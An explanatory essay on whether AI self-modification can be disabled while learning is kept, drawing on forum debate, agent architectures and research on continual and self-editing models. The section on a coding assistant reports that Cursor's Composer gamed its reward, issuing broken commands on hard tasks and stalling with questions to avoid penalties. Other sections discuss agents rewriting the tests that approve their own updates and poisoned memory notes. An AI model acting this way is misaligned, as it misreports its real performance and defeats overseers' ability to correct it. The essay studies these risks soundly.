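# Can self-modification be switched off in an AI system when learning cannot?

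## What does it mean that learning is mandatory and self-modification optional?

An artificial intelligence system can change in two ways after its designers finish building it. It can learn, which means that experience alters its behaviour through an update process the designers fixed in advance. It can also modify itself more deeply, by altering whatever governs its learning and its choices: the update process, its code, its architecture, its objective, or the test that decides which changes take effect. A spam filter that adjusts to newly reported messages is learning, while one that rewrote its own definition of spam would be modifying itself. The two ideas have been linked since the start of computing. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that a machine altering its own instructions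 is a mechanism for learning.

One short argument from the AI safety forums is that a capable system has to learn, but its developers could turn off self-modification. If so, they can remove a class of risk while giving up little ability.

### The original claim

The argument comes from a comment under *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI safety. The post criticises the forum for largely dropping the subject of self-modification in artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with the full range of human intellectual ability) just when ordinary programming tools had made it testable. One such tool, BPF, lets a user's program run code inside the core of the Linux operating system, and another lets a programmer inject new behaviour into the Julia language's compiler while it runs. The thread is therefore about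 source code, and the post explicitly distinguishes these methods from programs that get their behaviour from trained numbers. Most present-day AI systems are trained programs of this kind, so anyone who applies the claim to them must first restate it in those terms.

One commenter doubted that self-modification needed separate study, because the question of how an AGI could safely modify itself seemed much the same as how a person could program a safe AGI. The challenges also didn't seem "wildly different" from those of safe learning, since "learning changes the agent too". Both raise the problem of goal stability, which is whether a system still pursues the same ends after it has changed. Both can also cause an ontological crisis, in which a system's picture of the world changes so much that goals framed in the old terms lose their meaning. But the commenter considered learning "basically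 mandatory", whereas deeper self-modification "could (probably IMO) be turned off if necessary", at least until a system is "so superhumanly advanced that it can solve the problem itself".

The claim that learning is mandatory and self-modification optional comes from one sentence in a comment about research priorities, and the commenter hedged nearly every part of it. "Basically" leaves room for exceptions. The commenter gives no argument that learning is mandatory, but the usual argument is that a system that stops learning falls behind the world it works in. With "could" and "if necessary", the commenter describes something developers are able to do, without predicting that they will do it. "Probably" leaves open that the switch may not work. Another participant in the thread saw reason to worry because self-modification is a special case of running arbitrary code, which computer security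 has never reliably prevented. "Deeper" implies that learning is already a shallow form of self-modification, but the commenter doesn't say where shallow ends.

The oddest hedge is the time limit, which falls when a system could work out safe self-modification for itself and nobody needs the switch any longer. But a system might be able to get around the switch before it can change itself safely, and nothing the commenter promised covers that case.

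### The parts of an AI agent

Applying the claim to a present-day system requires knowing what in the system can be changed. Most current AI products are built around a language model, a neural network that developers train on text until it can produce text of its own. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act, such as by opening files, running programs, or calling other services.

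| Part | What it is | What changes it | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in the network that determine its behaviour | A training run, or a direct edit of the numbers | The developer |
| Context | The text the model is working from at the moment | Each new instruction, message or file | The user and the developer; the agent too, when it opens a file |
| Stored notes | Text that outlasts a session and returns to the context later | Someone, or the agent, writing to a file | The user and the agent |
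| Harness | The code, prompts, tools and notes around the model | A software release or a change of settings | The developer, and the user within limits |
| Update rule | The procedure that turns experience into new weights or notes | New training or memory code | The developer |
| Objective | What the update rule pushes towards, such as a reward score | A revised reward or a new target | The developer |
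| Gate | The test or approval a change must pass before it takes effect | New tests or a new pass mark | The developer |

Stored notes belong to the harness, but they need a row of their own because the agent itself often writes them.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put most of these parts into one formula. They write an agent system as Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W). Γ is the architecture, meaning the order in which the components run and hand work to one another; ψ is the model, C the context with its memory, and W the set of tools. After each task the system has a trajectory τ, the record of what it observed and did, and some feedback r. An updating strategy f then produces the next version:

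Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

The designer's problem is to choose f so that U, a score of performance, is as high as possible when summed over a series of tasks. Both f and U lie outside Π, so an update can give the agent a new model, new notes or new tools without changing the rule that made the update or the score used to judge it. Learning is the case in which a fixed f changes ψ or C. A system that altered f or U would be modifying itself in the deeper sense, and so would one that rewrote its architecture or the code of its harness. Gao and colleagues count changes to the architecture and harness as self-evolution too, so their term is wider than learning, and it does not settle which changes a developer could do without.

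### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Today's large language models mostly go through four steps, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes. In training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model's output comes closer to the training text or earns a better score. The developer then stops training and freezes the weights. Evaluators, on the developer's staff or at a government institute, test the frozen model for dangerous abilities and for its willingness to refuse harmful requests. Users get the model only after this testing, and their conversations don't change its weights. The developer may well collect feedback and train a second version, which goes through the same steps.

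Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for programmers, presents the freeze as a guarantee to customers. Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and it releases updated versions under new names. The guarantee covers only the model, so Anthropic may still change the software that routes requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe material, and the sampling logic that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. These changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

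The alternative is continual learning, in which the model keeps training while people use it, so its weights keep changing. After six months, users are dealing with weights that no evaluator has tested. According to the Oxford essay from January 2026, continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for frontier models, the most capable of the time, and was still fairly far off.

That observation already casts some doubt on whether learning is "mandatory". Developers of the leading models had switched off one kind of learning, weight change during use, and sold the resulting models to a great many people. They had kept training before use and in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its current input without changing its weights.

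### One assistant, five changes

Suppose a software team installs its packages with the program pnpm, but its coding assistant keeps using the more common npm. A programmer corrects it, and the assistant uses pnpm for the rest of the conversation because the correction is now part of the text it works from. This is in-context learning, and it is shallow because the lesson is lost when the session ends. In Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, every session begins with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's documentation.

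So the assistant saves a note. In Claude Code, the user writes a file of instructions, and the model writes an "auto memory" of corrections, the user's preferences, facts about the project and pointers to outside information. The model decides what is worth keeping in this memory. At the start of each later conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines of the memory's index or the first 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. Users can read, edit or delete the notes, or turn the memory off. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of change with a separate rule, in which the next state of the context depends on its present state, a new observation, the task and the feedback received. The model's weights don't change, but the note persists, and the paper treats that persistence as a distinct opening for attack because a false or hostile line in the memory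 can steer much later sessions.

A larger step is to update the assistant's weights on what its users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its model Composer through reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the process to March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into reward signals. It then computes new values for all the weights and tests the updated model. If the tests show no significant decline in performance, Cursor releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up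 messages fell by 3.13%. For an earlier model that suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

Composer is close to continual learning, but each user still talks to a frozen version that has passed its tests. Cursor has kept the old sequence and runs it several times a day. By the definition above, this is entirely learning, not self-modification, even though it updates every weight in the model, because Cursor's staff wrote the update rule and the model has no control over it.

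The same weights can also change without the update rule. In a November 2026 preprint reported by The Rio Times, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model of 27 billion weights access to those weights, graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a programming workspace with the training tools disabled. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing the result. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This direct edit counts as deeper self-modification because the model itself chose which weights to alter and how. The evidence is thin so far. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and covers only one family of models, in which three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Still, the LessWrong commenter could not think of any experiment of this kind. Hindustan Times' *AI models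 can tinker with one another's brains* (2026) describes a related result from the same month, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a fault in a much smaller model by adjusting that model's weights. One system altering another is not self-modification, though the skill involved looks much the same.

Suppose the software team's assistant keeps losing track of large projects, so it rewrites its own harness, editing the code that selects which files it sees and adding a search tool. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sorts the ways agents change themselves into model, memory, tools and workflow, and a rewritten harness is a change of tools, workflow or both. Research systems have done this. The Rio Times cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in May 2025, as one that rewrote its own code. In a commercial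 product, the developer normally controls the harness. Anthropic draws this boundary inside Claude Code, where notes and instructions are guidance the model may fail to follow, while the surrounding program enforces the settings whatever the model does. A coding assistant puts more strain on this boundary than most software would, because its job is to edit code, the harness is code, and only permissions separate the harness from the files it edits.

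Finally, the assistant changes the test that approves its updates. At Cursor this would mean Composer altering the test battery, or the pass mark, that decides whether new weights are released. Jackson and colleagues don't report this, but they do describe what the model did while people controlled the reward and the tests. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts then carried no penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because code it never wrote could not lower its score. Through monitoring, the staff noticed that the editing rate was falling, and they rewrote the reward function. They could fix the problem because they still controlled the objective. An assistant that controlled the test for its own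 updates could approve a faulty version of itself, which would then control the test for the next version.

The system's own discretion does not grow steadily along this series. The assistant uses its own judgement when it saves a note, a slight change that counts as learning, but has no discretion when Cursor retrains all its weights. Gao and colleagues call this discretion the "locus of autonomy" and use it to distinguish self-evolution from pipelines in which engineers curate the data and schedule the updates. By that test, saving a note is closer to self-evolution than Cursor's five-hourly retraining. Under the LessWrong claim, the distinction depends instead on whether the designers fixed the process of change, so both the note and the retraining count as learning.

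### What would decide the claim

Learning can be mandatory while self-modification is optional only if the two are distinct. The five changes can overlap, even though they look distinct in a list. For example, when an assistant saves a note containing an instruction about how to take notes, it uses a learning mechanism to change how it learns. Developers can still build a switch based on the distinction if such cases are rare, but if they are pervasive, there may be nothing definite for the switch to turn off.

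Either half of the claim could then be wrong without the other. Learning might be less necessary than the commenter supposed, at least in some forms, as the success of frozen models suggests. Deeper self-modification might also be harder to turn off, or to keep off, in a system whose ordinary work is writing and running code.

Switching off self-modification may do little for oversight, the human ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. If safe learning poses much the same problems as safe self-modification, as the commenter assumes, then a developer who turns off self-modification but keeps learning still faces most of those problems.

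## Is there a real line between learning and self-modification?

To turn off self-modification but keep learning, a developer has to know which changes are self-modification and which are only learning. In ordinary software, the obvious dividing line is between a program's instructions and the data they work on. A spam filter that learns from a reported message adds to its data but doesn't change its instructions. On this view, a system modifies itself only when it changes its instructions.

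### Program and data

Hardware can enforce this division. Software can't overwrite instructions held in read-only memory, so designers could store an AI system's goals there. The system might still simulate a copy of itself with different goals, but it would judge the result by its actual goals, just as a novelist can work out a murderer's next move without wanting to kill anyone. People who defend the line on AI safety forums rely on this distinction between modelling a changed self and becoming one. The distinction breaks down if the system starts acting on whatever the simulated copy recommends, which read-only memory can't prevent.

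Critics on the same forums reply that data can work as instructions. Nearly all computers keep both in the same memory, and a string of numbers counts as an instruction only because something executes it. A Python script, for example, is a text file that a program called the interpreter reads and carries out. Rewriting the script changes what the computer does without changing the interpreter. Plain English works the same way when a language model is the interpreter. If a coding assistant finds "run the tests before saving" in its notes and does so, the note has worked as a line of code, and an assistant that wrote the note has programmed itself in a small way. Keeping code and data in separate memories wouldn't prevent this, because the interpreter would still carry out instructions found in the data.

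The line is even harder to draw for neural networks. By the software test, training a network changes only data, since the weights are numbers in a file. But the network's behaviour depends far more on those numbers than on the code that multiplies them together. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the weights as the network's program. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight slightly at every step to reduce the error, and nobody reviews the adjustments one by one. If the weights are a program, each step rewrites it, and unreviewed modification is already normal practice in AI development.

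Defenders of the distinction can answer that gradient descent is something developers do to a system, and that it would become self-modification if the system learned when to run it on itself and which data to use. This answer keeps the distinction, but it now depends on who decides on the change rather than on what changes. A stricter version defines self-modification as understanding one's own design and improving it on purpose, so a toddler who grows up to be an engineer has only learned and matured. This definition works fairly well for people but much less well for a language model that edits its notes, because there is no agreed way to tell whether the model understands its own design.

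### The same ten agents

In 2011, Ben Goertzel set out to write about how OpenCog, the general AI architecture he works on, might program itself. He explains in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* that he found the difference between self-modification and learning so hard to state that he wrote about that instead.

His main example compares two systems. System B has ten thinking processes built into its design. System A has only a simple operating system on which processes can run and adapt to one another, but someone has loaded it with ten processes that closely match B's. If B improves one of its ten processes, it has altered its own infrastructure, which most people would call self-programming. If A makes the same improvement, it has altered some content, which looks like ordinary learning. But the two systems behave almost identically both before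 and after the change.

The problem arises within a single system, OpenCog. Its designers can write its inference process in C++, as part of the fixed infrastructure, or as a "schema", a small program stored where the system can learn about it. Goertzel imagines a version of OpenCog that can read its own C++ code, reason about it, and recompile itself. He sees no fundamental difference between that version editing the C++ and editing the schema.

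Goertzel concludes that self-programming is a matter of degree. For a feature x of a system over a period T, he proposes:

self-programming(x; T) = amount of learning about (x; T) × intelligence-criticality(x; T)

The amount of learning is how far a feature x has changed in a way that goes with higher intelligence. Intelligence-criticality is how well changes in x predict changes in the whole system's intelligence. The score is the product of the two. For example, using invented numbers from 0 to 1, a little learning (0.2) about a crucial feature (0.9) scores 0.18, which is more than the 0.09 for a lot of learning (0.9) about an unimportant feature (0.1).

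This seems reasonable as a description, but a developer could not use it to switch self-modification off. To compute the score, the developer would have to measure general intelligence and average it over many possible histories or systems. Ordinary training of a neural network would also score near the top, because few features predict a network's intelligence better than its weights, so a ban on high scores would ban training. Goertzel was ambivalent about whether self-programming is an important idea. He was also unsure that designers would notice it, because a system might develop its own thinking processes that became more important to it than anything its programmers wrote.

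### Five parts of a learner

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, avoid a single dividing line and ask which part of the learner has changed. They write the learner's state at time t as

s_t = (A_t, H_t, Z_t, F_t, M_t)

and treat each letter as an axis along which the system can modify itself.

| Part | What it covers | What a change does to the functions the learner can choose from |
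|---|---|---|
| A, update rule | Training method, schedules, when to stop | Nothing, unless a setting also alters H |
| H, representation | The set of functions available to the learner | Alters the set directly, usually by enlarging it |
| Z, architecture | Depth, wiring, routing between modules | Alters the set by way of H |
| F, substrate | The kind of machine and memory underneath | Matters only if it alters what the learner can compute or express |
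| M, filter | Choosing, ordering and approving edits | Adds nothing, but can block some changes |

A "function" here is a complete way of turning inputs into answers, and H is the set of functions the learner can choose from. The state does not include the learner's current weights. Ordinary learning picks one function from H based on the evidence so far and leaves s unchanged, which fits the idea of learning as change under a fixed process. Self-modification changes s, and in the paper's model the system makes such a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, a score it computes from its limited evidence and its circumstances.

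The paper's worked example combines a change of update rule with a change of representation. A learner sees a number x between −1 and 1 and must answer +1 or −1. It does this by taking the sign of a polynomial:

sign(w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d x^d)

The learner chooses the weights w, and the degree d limits which functions it can express. The learner can also choose its optimiser, the method that searches for good weights, from a short list that includes gradient descent and a second-order method, which uses the error's curvature as well as its slope.

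Suppose d is 1 and the correct answers are −1 at x = −0.5, +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 0.5. With d = 1 the polynomial is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once, so the answer can change sign only once as x increases, but these data need two changes. If the learner replaces gradient descent with the second-order method, it may find its best line sooner, but it still searches the same set of functions, so that line gets at least one of the three points wrong.

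If the learner raises d to 2, it can use 0.1 − x², which equals −0.15, 0.1 and −0.15 at the three points and gets all three right. The new set still contains every function in the old one, since the learner can set w₂ to zero, but it also contains functions that no optimiser could have found before. However, a polynomial of degree d can match any pattern of answers on d + 1 different points, including a pattern full of mistakes. A learner that raises d whenever doing so improves its score can eventually fit anything it has seen, and a perfect fit is then no evidence that it will get new cases right. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner keeps its general guarantee of learnability only if there is a ceiling on this growth.

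Wang and colleagues class a system that changes its own update rule as an ordinary online learner, meaning one that updates as data arrive, even though changing the rule sounds like self-modification. They reason that a procedure such as "use gradient descent until the error stops falling, then use the second-order method" is still one procedure, which turns any history of data into a definite next update. If the designers fixed the list of optimisers and the rule for choosing among them, they fixed the whole update process, and switching optimisers is part of learning. A system that wrote an optimiser not on the list would be doing something other than this kind of learning.

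The same reasoning applies to hyperparameters, the settings that control training, which Wang and colleagues place on the boundary between learning and self-modification. The learning rate, or how far the weights move at each step, belongs to A, while the depth or width of a network changes H. Developers routinely search over both kinds of setting. The extra risk arises when a system can keep adding new options to the search.

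The paper lists retrieval memories, where a system stores information to look up later, among the changes that enlarge H, so by this scheme an agent's stored notes may go beyond ordinary learning. The agent arguably stays within a fixed set of functions if its developer has capped the memory's size, but if it can always add more memory, it resembles the learner that can always raise d.

### A model that writes its own training data

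SEAL, a method for making a language model produce the material for its own retraining, tests the line on a real system. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe it as two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of things the passage implies. Software then trains the model on that text:

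θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ stands for the old weights, SE for the self-edit, θ′ for the new weights, and SFT for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example text. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the software rewards self-edits that led to better answers and trains the model to write more like them, so the model gets better at writing its own training text.

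In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights learned facts from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions. Before training, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the passage. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding self-edits from a model that had not yet been through the outer loop raised it to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. Training with text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. The gap between 39.7% and 47.0% is the better measure of what the outer loop added, because the lead over GPT-4.1 is under one point.

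In a second experiment, the researchers used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, and let a model with 1 billion weights control more of its training. The model chose from a menu of ways to transform the example puzzles, such as rotating or flipping them. It also set the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which parts of the text counted towards the error. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the loop and none when the model only read the examples. A configuration designed by people reached 100%. The researchers tried five self-edits on each of only eight puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them with the right training. The 72.5% therefore represents 29 successes out of 40 and is weak evidence of how the method would do on harder problems.

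SEAL resembles self-modification in that its model influences its own weights, but most of the process is outside the model's control. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that rebuilds the software around the model. In practice, SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, and a fixed operation turns these into new weights. Researchers also chose the options available to the model and controlled the questions that determined the reward. Relative to those fixed parts, SEAL is learning, even when the model picks its own learning rate.

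If the distinction depends on who decides, SEAL falls between learning and self-modification. The model has learned which data to train on, but the surrounding program determines when training happens. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future model could also decide when to train, by choosing to update its weights partway through a chain of reasoning.

Another proposal in the same paper, which Zweiger and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, would move the line further. SEAL needs a set of questions for every passage, and most text doesn't come with any, so the researchers suggest that the model could write the questions too. It would then influence both its training and the measure of whether the training worked, and the reward would no longer be a standard set by someone else. The first version already shows how much depends on that standard. Its reward didn't penalise forgetting,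 and the model gradually got worse on earlier passages as the researchers applied a series of self-edits.

### Networks that learn their own update rule

SEAL keeps its training code separate from its model, but some networks are built without that separation. The idea for such networks goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, and he revived it with Irie and other researchers in 2022.

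Their starting point was DeltaNet, which has two sets of weights. The slow weights stay fixed during use and issue instructions for changing the fast weights, which adapt to each new input. DeltaNet has a clear line, since the slow weights act as the program and the fast weights as its data. Irie and colleagues merged the two into a single matrix W, which changes itself as it reads. With some scaling functions left out, each step goes as follows:

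1. From the input x, the matrix produces an output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β.
2. The matrix looks up the value it currently stores under k, and the value it stores under q.
3. It changes the value under k towards the value under q, by an amount that depends on β.

So the matrix determines which of its own contents to change, what to change them to, and how strongly. Because the output, key, query and learning rate all come from W, a change to W also affects how W will change next. But the update in step 3 always follows the same formula, the delta rule, and conventional training fixes the starting values of W.

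In these tests, removing the line between program and data helped only when the task changed. The self-changing matrix, which has no such line, and DeltaNet, which keeps the two apart, were first tested on Mini-ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Both scored 47.0% when they had to recognise new kinds of image from a single example of each. With five examples of each, DeltaNet was slightly ahead, at 62.7% to 61.4%. When the task changed without warning from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-changing matrix scored 53.3% on the photographs, about three points more than DeltaNet's 50.4%. These were small networks on small tasks, so the results give only a rough estimate of the benefit.

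Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nested Learning*, a paper largely from Google, that there is no real line between learning and self-modification. They describe a model and its training as a set of nested learning problems that differ mainly in how often they update. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the attention mechanism adapts to every new piece of text, while other weights stop changing when training ends. An optimiser is also a learner, because it keeps a running memory of past errors and uses it to set the next step. They even describe ordinary training as self-referential, since the error signal that changes the weights depends on the current weights. On this view, architecture and optimiser are the same kind of thing at different levels, and there is no clear border between training and use.

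The same paper nevertheless makes its own distinction between learning and self-modification. It says that a network in which every component adapts to the input text still lacks self-modification. The network counts as self-modifying only if each component also generates the values it will learn from. The researchers built this version and combined it with a set of memories that update at different speeds. They call the result Hope and report that it beat other continual-learning methods on three text-classification tasks.

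Hope has separate components for the content it stores, the keys, the values, the learning rate, and how fast old content fades. All of these components change during use. Its designers fixed the form of the update, the error measure it reduces, and one projection that produces queries. Conventional training sets the starting state of every component. Hope has fewer fixed parts than DeltaNet, and its learning rate comes from a component that is itself learning.

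Behrouz and colleagues also mention that a designer can stop any level from updating, which weakens their case against the line in practice. Ending training is just a decision to stop one level. A designer could also freeze the part of Hope that sets the learning rate while the stored content kept changing. This would restore something like DeltaNet's division, so the theory shows that the line is a design choice but doesn't show that designers are unable to draw it.

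Some later work suggests that self-modification may have to be limited. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part of Hope to images, found that the unconstrained update hindered stability. Its designers therefore controlled the size of each step, which again limited how the network could change itself.

### A line relative to something fixed

All these systems keep some part fixed, and Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that they must. Modification is something one part does to another, so the part doing the modifying has to stay as it is at least while the change takes place. The paper, which was still under review, expresses this in algebra. If U is the operation that updates a system, then a structure X counts as stable under U when

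UX − XU = 0

which means that the order in which U and X are applied makes no difference. A Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, keeps its background rules of proof fixed. Systems in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine keep the benchmark that scores each new version. The algebra makes the idea precise, but it doesn't establish that real AI systems fit it.

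Even if every change needs something to stay fixed, as Perrier argues, it doesn't follow that the same thing stays fixed through every change. An agent could use its code editor to rewrite its test program on Monday, then use the new test program to approve a new editor on Tuesday. Each change would leave one of the two programs alone, but after both changes neither original would remain. Wang and colleagues face the same difficulty with the filter M. If the system can edit the filter, something has to guard it, and that guard needs a guard too. They suggest keeping the filter immutable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to it to preserve the same limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

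The line between learning and self-modification is real, but only relative to a component that designers have named and kept fixed. Cursor's coding model learns by this standard, because the company's staff control the training code and the release tests. SEAL also learns, because its fine-tuning step and its questions stay fixed. In Irie's matrix, no line separates what the network knows from how it learns, but there is still a line between the matrix and the delta rule, which stays fixed. An agent that can edit its notes, harness and tests with equal ease has no line until someone decides which of those files it may not write to.

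Self-modification is therefore optional only in a narrow sense. A developer can list particular components and stop the system from changing them, but can't switch off self-modification in general, because no general test distinguishes it from learning. Changes to anything left off the list count as learning, however much they alter what the system does.

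## Can learning be switched off?

Learning that changes a model's weights is easy to switch off, and the developers of most language models do so before release. The software that produces replies only reads the weights, and changing them takes separate training code. If nobody runs that code on the deployed model, its weights stay the same, and the developer can confirm this by comparing them with the released ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, notes that even a user's praise for a good answer doesn't change the weights.

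Developers freeze models to make them easier to test, and also to keep users from damaging them. If every user's feedback adjusted the weights, hostile users could teach the model to be racist. Well-meaning users could also do damage through catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it learns in a shared set of weights, so training it on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first observed this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

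People other than the original developer can sometimes turn a model's learning back on. Google's Vertex AI service lets customers adapt its Gemini models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, so the customer's version still learns. Anyone who downloads an open model can also start training it again.

If the LessWrong commenter is right that learning is "mandatory", that must hold for the kinds of learning that freezing leaves on.

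### What a frozen model still learns

Suppose a shop tells a frozen model that "blue" in its records marks a refund and "green" an exchange. The model can apply this code to the next hundred records, even though it never saw the code in training, because a language model computes each new piece of text, or token, from everything before it in the context. As the model reads, the software stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, and the attention mechanism uses them to process later tokens. The shop's message changes the cache, and therefore the replies, without changing any weights.

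This in-context learning differs from thinking for longer. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two by whether the change persists. A model that generates several answers and picks the best may do better on one question, but the system is usually unchanged when the next question arrives. The shop's code, by contrast, lasts as long as it stays in the context.

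According to the same survey, older research on continual learning assumed that a system learns in a dedicated training stage, where gradient descent stores the results in its weights. Agents now also build up ability in their harness, through memories, libraries of reusable skills and rules of interaction that they refine from feedback. Freezing the weights stops the learning that the older research studied, but learning in the harness continues.

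If a developer turns off stored notes, users have to repeat corrections they made in earlier sessions. A developer can also limit in-context learning by shortening the context or clearing it after every reply. But an assistant with a cleared context can't follow a conversation, and a coding agent can't use the error message from the program it has just run.

Removing in-context learning altogether would be far more damaging, because a user's instructions are part of the context, and a model that couldn't adapt to its context couldn't follow them. The damage would also be hard to measure, since such a model would fail a test just because it couldn't follow the test's instructions. The evidence for the value of in-context learning is mostly indirect. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020, and companies have since competed to lengthen their models' contexts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could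 hold about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels.

In-context learning has limits. In SEAL's small puzzle test, the model succeeded only after retraining, which raises the question of whether a model can learn some things only by changing its weights.

### Byrnes's argument from amnesia

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, thinks AGI will need continual learning or something with similar effects, although he also thinks it is bad for safety. He gives the example of a system in training that has learned that demand curves usually slope down, which suggests that a minimum wage should reduce employment. It then learns that many studies find no such effect. To reconcile the two, the system has to form a more nuanced picture, which it can build on from then on.

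The system could instead meet the same contradiction after release. A brain would deal with it in the same way as before, because it has no separate training phase. A conventional language model changes its weights during training but only its temporary activity after release, so its designers have to solve what Byrnes regards as the core problem of AGI twice, by two different methods. He finds it more plausible that they will solve it once. He compares a person without continual learning to someone with complete anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories.

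The first part of this argument gives designers a reason to prefer continual learning, but it doesn't rule out the two-method approach, which language models already use with some success. One reader also questioned the comparison with amnesia, objecting that people who take the sedative Rohypnol can't form long-term memories but can still remember a name from a couple of minutes ago. If short-term memory is a separate process, it may correspond to in-context learning, and a frozen model would lack only the long-term kind. Byrnes was mildly surprised but kept his view, because the biochemistry of memory allows other explanations.

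Byrnes makes a more testable claim in the discussion under his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He predicts that a language model trained on text without any linear algebra, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context, would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books. He argues that a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication. If these concepts aren't in the weights, the model has to work them out again, in order, within every pass. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so she no longer has to puzzle over matrices when she gets to eigenvectors.

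Another participant replied that the model doesn't have to do all this in one pass. It can write down an explanation of a matrix and read it back, which feeds the upper layers' results to the lower layers as text. The cached results for that explanation could then serve the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just more textbook material, which the next pass would still have to make sense of from scratch. The participant agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suited its own early layers. The participant also doubted that automating AI research would require so many new concepts, since existing ones still allow plenty of easy improvements.

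Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. He argues that real understanding comes from the weights, citing the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with unusual private code. Both observations also fit the weaker view that weights are better than context for holding new concepts. If Byrnes is right, freezing matters most in work where new ideas depend on other new ideas, such as founding a branch of mathematics, and much less when the shop explains its colour code.

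### Problems whose best agents never stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. Most of their paper, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, is about what it means for an agent to stop learning.

They start with a history h, the sequence of actions and observations so far. An agent λ is a rule that turns any history into probabilities for the next action. The researcher then picks a set of agents, Λ_B, as a "basis". For a neural network, each member of the basis could be the network with one particular setting of its weights. A learning rule σ selects a member after each history. The basis "generates" the agent if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour:

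λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can occur

Here σ(h) is the selected member, and σ(h)(h) is what that member does. The agent "reaches" the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single member forever, meaning it has stopped learning. A continual learning agent is generated by the basis but never reaches it. The problem is continual if, among the agents available to the designer, every agent that achieves the highest performance, v(λ, e), in the environment e is a continual learning agent.

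In the paper's illustration, an agent moves around a grid with walls and rewards. At each step there is a 0.001 chance that the grid changes to another of ten versions, so a version lasts about 1,000 steps on average, and the agent can't see which one it is in. One learner adjusted its estimates by the same proportion throughout, while another made smaller and smaller adjustments until they reached zero. Over 250 runs, the learner that kept adjusting earned more reward. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, since they had built the environment so that no fixed policy could be best for long.

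The definition assumes that a reward function captures all the agent's goals. It also assumes a limited basis, because if one setting of the weights were best forever, the best agent could find it and stop learning. Whether an agent counts as still learning also depends on which basis the researcher chooses. For example, a frozen language model that adapts to earlier messages has stopped learning if each member of the basis is a network that reads the whole history with fixed weights. If each member reads only the latest message, the same model keeps switching between members and may never stop. Abel and colleagues accept that a different basis can give a different answer, but they argue that the available computing power and the design of the network narrow the choice in practice.

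The definition also doesn't measure how much reward an agent loses if it stops learning. The best agent might earn twice as much reward as the best frozen one or only slightly more, and the problem would count as continual in both cases.

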